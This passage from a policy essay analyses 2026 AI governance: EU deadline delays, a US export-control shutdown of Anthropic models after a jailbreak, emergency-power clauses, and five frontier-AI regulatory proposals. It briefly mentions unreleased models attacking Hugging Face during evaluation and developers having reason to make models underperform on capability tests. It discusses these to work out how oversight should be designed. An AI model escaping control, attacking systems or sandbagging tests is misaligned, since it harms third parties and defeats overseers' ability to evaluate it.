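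Other changes, including any addition to the list of banned practices, need new legislation. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether that list or the high-risk list needs changing. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether to add whole new high-risk areas and on how well supervision works. A review of the entire Act is due by 2 August 2029.

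### Learning or retreat?

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that it entered into force on 27 July. Most of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun six days later.

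| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

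The dates for the duties on developers of general-purpose models did not change. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The postponement therefore affects hiring tools and medical devices far more than frontier models.

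Supporters present the changes as a response to experience. The Omnibus explains that technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise justifies the delay on the grounds that companies should have the standards before they have to meet the requirements. This is reasonable, because a small company that makes medical software can't easily prove "adequate accuracy" when nobody has said how to measure it, and it may not be able to find an approved body to check the proof.

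The new ban is better evidence of learning. It followed a scandal in which people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people. The original Act had not specifically banned this, and legislators did so within about a year. The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to respond within four months when a national authority sends it a request about an AI system that only the Office supervises. The Office must say whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't.

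Critics can reply that the evidence concerned preparation for the high-risk duties, not whether they work, because they had never applied. The politics also favoured deregulation. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council, describes the law as part of a campaign that began when EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in 2024. Besides delaying duties, the law weakened some. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support such understanding.

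The delay also has a lasting effect, because private companies can keep selling and using high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Each month of delay lets more systems qualify. Frequent software updates may end the exemption for many of them, but companies will have some reason to avoid calling an update significant.

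Some critics think the Omnibus did too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU delayed the duties without deciding whether they were right, so companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

By the standard of planned adaptation, the ban was improvised learning, and the postponement was mostly a retreat that poor preparation had made hard to avoid. The postponement did not come from a scheduled review, and it was based on evidence about the cost of complying but none about the harm the duties might prevent. It will also make the next review less useful, because the Omnibus did not change the Act's review dates. The report due on 2 August 2028 can draw on only eight months of experience with the duties for most high-risk uses, and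 none with the duties for AI built into products, which begin that day.

Under the American hazardous-waste law, a strict rule took effect if the regulator was late, but in the EU, late standards postponed the duties. Companies whose experts sit on the standards committees could benefit from the delay. This is a bad arrangement even if nobody caused the delay deliberately. It is also hard for outsiders to check, and on 27 November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

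If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give companies the same legal protection. But the Commission has no deadline for doing so, and the Omnibus lists common specifications among the things that were late. The EU could still fix this before December 2027 by requiring the Commission to publish specifications by, say, next June for any duty that still lacks a standard.

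## Designing emergency powers with limits

Even the quickest of these procedures takes months, and someone using a model to attack hospital computers can do a lot of damage in a day. Governments therefore need emergency orders, which are binding instructions that take effect before the ordinary procedure is complete. Some of the usual safeguards have to come after the order, and whoever designs the emergency power has to decide how soon, and what happens to the order if an official skips one.

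| Element | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | A stated kind and size of harm, likely to occur before the ordinary procedure could finish | Officials can call any unwelcome product an emergency |
| Written finding | The evidence and reasons, signed by a named official | Nobody can test the reasons later |
| Notice where time allows | A warning and a chance to fix the problem, or written reasons for skipping them | The government shuts down a model that the developer could have fixed in a day |
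| Expiry date | The order ends on a fixed day unless an official makes a new finding | A temporary order becomes permanent because nobody acts |
| Hearing | The developer sees the evidence and answers it, and the government has to prove its case | A mistake lasts as long as the order |
| Court review | A judge can suspend or cancel the order | Officials are the only judges of their own decision |
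| Report to the legislature | Legislators get a copy within days | Secret orders pile up and nobody notices a pattern |
| Conditions for lifting | The order states what has to change | Officials can keep adding demands |

An emergency power with all eight elements can satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability, although most of the explaining happens after the government has acted.

The size of the response also needs a limit. Office of Rep. Eshoo's *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* summarises a proposal to restrict the president's power to shut down communications networks. The president could act only against an imminent and specific threat, would have to use the least restrictive means, and would have to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. Under a similar rule for AI, an official would have to consider blocking one function or one group of users before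 withdrawing a whole model.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, no American statute gave the government a power of this kind over AI models, so it improvised one. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

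The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one. The article also points out that the 30 days run until release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no date for wider release. A cooperative developer and the government could therefore limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that developers might decline to take part or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

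Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. The department told the company to stop foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

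The public learned of the government's reasons mostly through anonymous officials. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which draws on reporting by Axios, the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The administration seems to have feared that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

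#### Whether using a model is an export

The letter's legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. But the rule Commerce cited covers military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models had.

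A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

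Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. However, the rule on releases to foreigners excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Treating distillation more strictly would be odd. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the letter in court on 23 June.

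#### The charge of arbitrariness

Transformer accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models but calls this decision "entirely arbitrary". No formal test or agreed threshold preceded it, and a report from Amazon about the jailbreak apparently triggered it. The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, notes that the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of Trump, still concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

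The public evidence doesn't establish the motive. The shutdown lasted about as long as the official had predicted, which fits the stated reason. But outsiders can't check whether the government's defences improved in those 19 days, or whether Fable's jailbreak was worse than those affecting rival models. A written finding would have protected an honest official as well as Anthropic by recording the reasons before anyone knew how the dispute would end.

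### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had asked for this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

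OpenAI's restriction lasted 12 days and caused much less disruption than Anthropic's withdrawal, but it is harder to hold anyone accountable for it. Anthropic received a letter that somebody could challenge in court, whereas OpenAI agreed to a request, so there was no order to appeal and no deadline for the government's decision. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic acted as an implicit threat. OpenAI may also have thought the request reasonable, but it could hardly have ignored what had just happened to its main rival.

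The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unpublished, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria. A bank with early access can test its defences against a new model before criminals get it, which gives it an advantage over banks without early access. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could secretly give its own party early access before an election and refuse the other party.

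Security justifies only some of this secrecy. As De Mooy notes, the government has long published the encryption strengths and computer speeds at which export controls apply, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the capabilities that make a model "covered" and keep the test questions secret.

De Mooy also wants a fixed maximum length for reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This default favours the developer, unlike the one in the hazardous-waste law, which favoured caution. The danger, as with the FDA's approval deadlines, is that time may run out before the testers finish. Release by default is therefore reasonable only if the government has a lawful emergency power to use when a late test finds something alarming.

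### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would create such a power. Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power works in stages:

| Stage | What the Secretary needs | Duration | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
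| Provisional order | A preliminary determination, after notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the risk can't wait | Up to 45 days | The Commerce Department, at a hearing; courts only on constitutional claims |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons, after any hearing has ended | 90 days | A federal court in Washington, DC |
| Renewal | A new finding based on the facts at the time | Up to 90 days, any number of times | The same court |

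An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, so the government could act within hours. The order can cover development and internal use as well as release, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. It also covers modified versions of the model, so a developer can't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. That is only about 5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, so the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations is probably the stronger deterrent.

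Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models, as would the two rival bills. Their comparison does not cover the time limits, the hearing or the exclusivity rule, so it doesn't show whether the revised bill keeps them. Legislators should check each of these limits, because keeping the power without them would mostly legalise what happened in June.

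### The June case under section 8

Suppose section 8 had been law when the government learned of Fable's jailbreak, and the Secretary had issued a provisional order on the day of the real letter.

- **Before 12 June.** Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, so there was apparently time for some notice. The Secretary would have had to let Anthropic respond and try to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the risk couldn't wait.
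- **12 June.** The order would have had to describe the danger, any available fix and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. It could have blocked only the hacking functions, or only unvetted users of any nationality.
- **By 15 June.** Four congressional committees would have received a copy. In reality the letter became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it.
- **By 22 June.** Anthropic could have applied for a hearing and seen the information behind the order. The Secretary would have had 30 days from the application to decide, and the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Anthropic could also have asked at any time for the order to end, and received an answer within 14 days.
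- **1 July.** The Secretary would have had to lift the order by this date if Anthropic had met its conditions or the danger had passed.
- **27 July.** The provisional order would have lapsed unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one, which could have run until 25 October at the latest. The Secretary could not have issued another provisional order without materially different facts.

Under the bill, Anthropic would have known much more about the accusation and how to answer it, but it might not have been able to get a court to review the order. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional claims, and a 19-day shutdown would probably have ended before then. The Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, only final ones, so the public might never have seen the reasons. A developer might argue that a provisional order issued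 without the proper steps is unenforceable, but the bill doesn't make clear whether a court could hear that argument in time.

The biggest weakness in section 8 is how little room it leaves judges. Export-control law has the same problem, but Legion Legaltech could at least file its case 11 days after the letter. A better clause would let a judge examine the evidence in private after about ten days and suspend a provisional order that had no serious basis. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so the government could act just as quickly. The Secretary should also publish a short notice of every provisional order, with the dangerous details removed.

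The hearing has limited independence because the Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, may choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Department's new head of AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. A technical assessment is required before a finding only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who wants to avoid this constraint has a reason not to publish any.

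#### Would the jailbreak have counted?

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same minimum of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars in damage. Among other incidents, it covers help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, so the jailbreak could plausibly have qualified. A White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about 10 billion dollars.

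But the bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk rather than the harm, so a small chance of a disaster five years from now is arguably a present risk. The definition also sets no minimum probability. Suppose a model earns 37 million dollars a day, a fifth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. Stopping it for 45 days would cost about 1.7 billion dollars in revenue. That is more than the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic, even before allowing for the chance that the attack never happens. Revenue is a crude measure of what society loses, and the comparison is very different if lives are at stake. Still, the Secretary should have to estimate how likely the harm is and explain why a narrower restriction wouldn't be enough.

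#### Ways around the clause

Section 8 applies only to restrictions that officials impose wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid its limits by calling the risk serious but not catastrophic and sending another export-control letter. Congress could close much of this gap by applying Section 8 to any federal order that withdraws a frontier model on safety or security grounds.

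The restriction on GPT-5.6 would be harder to prevent. Section 8 covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might cover an informal request. But only the developer can sue over an unauthorised action, and a developer that has chosen to cooperate is unlikely to do so.

Repeated renewals could also turn an emergency power into an ordinary one. The Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order power plants to run during emergencies. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open for 90 days when it was about to close, then kept renewing the order. Office of Sen. Markey's *Senator Markey’s No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act*, a critic's account, reports six plants kept open under this power, at a cost to customers of more than $273 million. The administration says the plants are needed for reliable electricity. Section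 8 requires a new finding for each renewal, but the same official makes it. If every renewal after the first needed a vote of Congress, the Secretary could stop a model without Congress for at most 225 days: 45 under the provisional order, 90 under the final order and 90 under one renewal.

### The phenformin suspension

American drug law has included a similar power since 1962. If the health secretary finds that a drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend its approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The best-known use was in 1977, and it is apparently the only one for a human drug.

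More than 300,000 Americans were taking phenformin, a drug that lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to suspend the drug. He did so on 25 July but gave doctors 90 days to move their patients to other treatments. The FDA completed the ordinary withdrawal procedure in November 1978, almost 16 months after Califano's order.

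Doctors who treated diabetes challenged the suspension, and a federal judge refused to block it. The judge accepted that a hazard can be imminent without being a sudden crisis, as long as serious harm is likely before the ordinary procedure could be completed. This is a better trigger than the one in section 8 because it lets officials use the emergency power only when the ordinary procedure would be too slow, which is the reason for having the power.

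There are several likely reasons why health secretaries have used the power so rarely:

- The law forbids the secretary to delegate the decision, so the FDA's own experts can't make it. A cabinet member has many other concerns and takes the blame personally if the decision is wrong.
- Drug companies usually withdraw a dangerous product when the FDA asks, partly because they fear lawsuits. In 2010, for example, the maker of the painkillers Darvon and Darvocet agreed to stop selling them at the FDA's request. The unused power probably makes such requests more persuasive.
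- The FDA can often reduce a danger with a warning or limits on who may prescribe the drug.
- A sudden suspension can harm patients who depend on the drug.

The Drug Enforcement Administration has a comparable power over pharmacies and distributors that handle controlled drugs, and has used it dozens of times in some years. The agency oversees far more businesses than there are dangerous new medicines, which explains part of the difference. But its own administrator can issue the orders, so which official holds the power probably matters too.

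Section 8 gives the decision to a cabinet secretary as well, which makes one person clearly responsible but risks the same hesitation. The bill partly addresses this. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to reply. Requiring a written answer within two days would make inaction a decision that somebody has to defend, much as the Health Research Group's petition did in 1977.

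Califano's 90-day transition is also worth copying where the danger allows it. In June, De Mooy points out, customers discovered that the government could without warning switch off a supplier they relied on. Section 8 lets the Secretary restrict particular users and uses, so an order could keep a hospital's system running under supervision while blocking everyone else.

If an AI emergency power works as the drug power has, officials will seldom use it and will mostly get what they want by asking. That would be quick and often sensible, but none of the clause's safeguards would apply to the requests. The FDA usually announces such a request and publishes its reasons, whereas the government has published no reasons for its request to OpenAI. Congress could require the Secretary to report any request to delay or restrict a frontier model within three days, the same deadline as for a formal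 order.

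## Conflicts between the principles, and how five proposals settle them

An informal request to delay a model works quickly partly because it skips the usual safeguards, and much of AI governance involves similar trade-offs. Reforms could at first improve accountability, decentralisation and flexibility together, because today's arrangements are weak on all three. Beyond some point, strengthening one principle weakens another, and each pair conflicts in a different way.

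### Flexibility against accountability

A regulator that can change its own rules has discretion, meaning it can choose among several lawful decisions. A court can check whether an official applied a fixed rule much more easily than it can judge whether the official was right to change one, especially if the evidence is technical and comes from the regulated companies. Discretion also makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator. A company that dislikes a fixed rule has to persuade a legislature to change it, but a regulator that revises its tests every year gives the company a yearly chance to influence them.

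In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal with the same title. Khan warns that "adaptive" institutions are also "discretionary" ones, and that developers, as the most technically capable party in frontier AI, can keep influencing a body that updates its own standards.

The usual remedy is a set procedure for changes, with public comment and court review, but this takes time. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents. Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report.

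A quicker remedy is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A regulator could tighten a safety test at once and justify the change afterwards, but could loosen one only after the full procedure. The drawback is that overly strict rules will last longer than overly lax ones.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act took the opposite approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at which duties begin, but mentions no power to lower them. The regulator would therefore need a vote in Congress to extend the duties to smaller companies. But a compute threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous capability, and the regulator could only raise it.

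### Decentralisation against accountability

Three independent reviewers miss far fewer dangers than one, but only if each does its work regardless of what the others do. Because enforcement is expensive, each reviewer may hope that another will pay for it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma".

Suppose any one of $n$ agencies can bring a case that is worth $b$ to each of them and costs $c$ to whichever brings it, with $c$ smaller than $b$. An agency that acts gains $b - c$. If each of the others stays out with probability $x$, an agency that waits gains $b(1 - x^{n-1})$ on average. When the agencies can't coordinate and all behave alike, they settle where the two are equal, so $x^{n-1} = c/b$. The probability that nobody brings the case is then

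$$x^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

Adding enforcement agencies can make enforcement less likely. If the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit, a single agency always acts, but the chance that nobody acts is 4 percent with two agencies, 9 percent with three and 17 percent with ten.

The model's predictions are too pessimistic when agencies talk to one another or when officials, such as elected attorneys general, want credit for a big case. The model better fits dull, expensive work, such as checking whether a developer's published tests were adequate. Each body can also say afterwards that the matter was another's responsibility.

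A designer can ease this conflict by giving one body the main responsibility for each decision and letting a second step in if the first misses a deadline. But the second body can then act only after that delay, and it has to maintain expertise that it may rarely use, which is a likely target for budget cuts.

### Decentralisation against flexibility

Separate governments can try different rules at the same time. California gives developers longer to report most incidents than New York and Illinois do. In a few years, a legislator could compare the quality of the reports, which would not be possible with a single national deadline.

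A better rule is harder to adopt everywhere when more bodies must approve it. If $k$ bodies must all approve a change and each approves it independently with probability $p$, it passes with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.7$, a change passes 70 percent of the time if it needs one approval, 34 percent if it needs three, and 17 percent if it needs five. Political scientists call such bodies veto players, after the work of George Tsebelis. They also block bad changes, which is a reason to keep some of them.

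One way to ease this conflict is to require governments to agree only on rules where differences do real damage, such as the format of incident reports, and let each government change its other rules on its own. However, companies then have to follow several sets of rules. Another way is to change rules by majority vote, as under the Montreal Protocol, but this binds governments whose own voters never accepted the change.

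The remedies also interfere with one another. Court review restrains a regulator's discretion, but it also adds another body that can block a revision. Adding a safeguard against every conceivable abuse may prevent capture only by leaving the agency unable to act.

### Five designs from 2026

Five proposals settle these conflicts differently, and two of them come from developers. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint Khan examines, on 2 June. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published eight days later, sets out duties for developers and several ways to enforce them.

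The other three are in Congress. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act dates from November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican). Hashim and colleagues find the same basic structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and government power to block dangerous models.

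In the table, "July" marks a detail from the earlier FRONTIER Act, which the revision may have changed. A dash marks a point that the comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not cover.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | The developer and an independent evaluator | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
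| Who can block a release | Only the developer | An agency or a court, depending on the option legislators choose | The Commerce Secretary, over an imminent catastrophic risk (July) | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who reviews the regulator | No procedure given | Courts, under some options | Federal courts; Congress also receives reports (July) | — | Sponsors promise "due process" |
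| Who may revise standards | CAISI, together with developers | An agency, which reviews coverage at least yearly | A new under secretary, by public rule-making (July) | — | The government, including CAISI |
| What states keep | Laws outside frontier safety | Everything, unless a strong federal law takes over specific functions | Stronger laws | Stronger laws | Stronger laws |
| When duties begin | Evaluations start once CAISI has the capacity | Outside evaluation within six months of enactment | Three sets of rules due in 180 days (July) | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

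### An evaluator that can only advise

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

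The best argument for this design is that it would stop officials from delaying a product to punish a company, a practical concern after the events of June 2026. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim. He thinks disclosure and later liability would be adequate for most risks, but not for catastrophes such as pandemics, which a lawsuit can't undo.

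The deadline weakens evaluation most when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submit 30 models, 18 can be released without a completed evaluation. Developers would partly control the number of unevaluated releases, since they decide how many new versions to submit. Khan suggests either giving CAISI a limited extension when it is overloaded, instead of letting the model through, or guaranteeing it enough money to keep up. The Great American AI Act draft implied funding of about 100 million dollars a year, roughly ten times the centre's present budget. Khan expects hiring to be the main difficulty, because AI companies can pay experts more.

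Khan's broader criticism is that the blueprint could override state laws too early. It would have Congress copy the main state laws, add CAISI's evaluations and then override state laws on the same risks. But there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI). If Congress overrides the states before those methods exist, state protections will disappear years before the federal ones work.

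The order in which the parts take effect therefore matters as much as the parts themselves. A statute could keep each state duty in force until the federal regulator has tested a stated number of models under the duty that replaces it. OpenAI's blueprint suggests a similar order by referring to preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but it sets no test for when a framework counts as being in place.

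### Anthropic's framework and its October bill

Anthropic wants governments to have some way to "block or deter" models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it offers a range of options and says policymakers could start with a lighter one. Its proposed duties would apply to companies that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and either earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than 1 billion on AI research and development.

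In the fullest version, an agency could act on four kinds of violation. Three concern the process: a report or evaluation is missing, the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that a model in use poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

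Anthropic pairs this power with possible limits. One would make the agency go to court for every remedy, with temporary measures allowed in an emergency. Another, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. This is an unusually direct answer to the conflict between flexibility and accountability, because anyone could check whether one of the four violations had occurred. But the agency could not act if government scientists found a danger that the outside evaluator had missed.

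In its October lobbying, the company appeared to accept weaker rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

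A spokesperson for Anthropic said the bill represented the June framework. But the bill's blocking provision looks considerably narrower than the framework's. A model that would probably help someone build a weapon next year poses a significant risk, but arguably not an imminent one. The June framework had also proposed pooled or government funding to make evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

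Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after criticism from safety advocates. The episode is a good reason to judge company proposals by their statutory text, because "a way to block dangerous models" can describe a power that officials would use or one that they almost never could.

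### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. In August, Schiff and other Democratic senators had pressed the administration over how unpredictable this informal oversight was, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in law. A licensing law could provide that, so criticising the informal oversight is consistent with supporting the Act.

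The main difference between MONITOR and OpenAI's blueprint is that if the regulator does nothing, a developer can release its model under the blueprint but not under a licensing law like MONITOR. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has most of the evidence. This is sensible for a model that might help somebody cause a pandemic.

But it also lets a regulator punish a company by not acting on its application, and a court can review a written refusal more easily than a failure to act. A regulator may also delay out of caution, as critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complain.

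Under English planning law, if a council doesn't decide on a building application in time, the applicant can appeal as though the council had refused, but can't start building. An AI licensing law could work the same way. If the regulator missed its deadline, the case would go to a judge, who could order a decision within days, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime. The regulator would have to explain its delay, and the public wouldn't bear the risk of a model that hadn't been fully tested. The drawback is that more of these cases would go to judges, who know little about frontier models.

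### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act draft is the most demanding of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

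FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations instead. OpenAI's blueprint also relies on private assessors, and Khan's analysis of it gives a reason to prefer government testers. Governments usually certify private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as the United States does for the security of cloud services. There are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Developers would also be unable to shop around for a lenient assessor.

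The argument is persuasive about numbers, but it depends on the government wanting to test, and CAISI's recent troubles make that uncertain. Private verifiers could keep working under an administration that had lost interest in AI safety, although someone would still have to act on their findings. It may be best for government evaluators to do most of the testing and for a few private teams to have access to the same systems, so that each can expose the other's omissions.

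#### Models that nobody has released

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the five designs because it came from experimental models. OpenAI's June blueprint would probably have missed it. The blueprint requires an evaluation before public release, and its reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models". Its periodic outside assessments would cover internal deployments, but might not have happened at the right time.

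Anthropic's framework has the same weakness as California's law, because loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act lists loss of control without that condition, so the attack would more likely have been reportable under that Act. An approval requirement like MONITOR's applies at release, which is too late to stop a model from escaping during a test.

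SAFE would have had the best chance of catching the attack. Its tests might have come too late, since the models attacked while they were still being evaluated. But a government evaluator working in the building could have seen the warning signs that OpenAI's staff decided were not serious enough to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face would also have had a clearer claim for damages.

#### Limits on the growth of capabilities

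SAFE is also the first bill to address the pace of AI development directly. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Inputs such as computing power are easier to check than capabilities, but limiting them achieves less than it appears to. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the computation needed for the same performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Together, these trends increase effective computation 11- to 14-fold a year. If CAISI limited training runs to doubling each year and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective computation would still grow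 5.6-fold a year.

Limits on capabilities avoid this problem but need reliable measurement. A developer that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to make its model perform badly on the test. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that relies on industry's benchmarks in effect lets industry regulate itself. CAISI would need to keep some of its tests secret and write the final versions itself.

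How fast AI should advance is also a broader question than whether one model is safe. The answer affects jobs, medicine and military power, and testing can't show what people should be willing to give up. OpenAI's blueprint agrees that democratic processes should set the pace, not any single company, but it would let CAISI only inform that decision. Under SAFE, an agency could make much of the decision itself. Congress could vote on a maximum rate of growth every year or two and leave CAISI to measure whether companies exceed it.

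#### The 18-month wait

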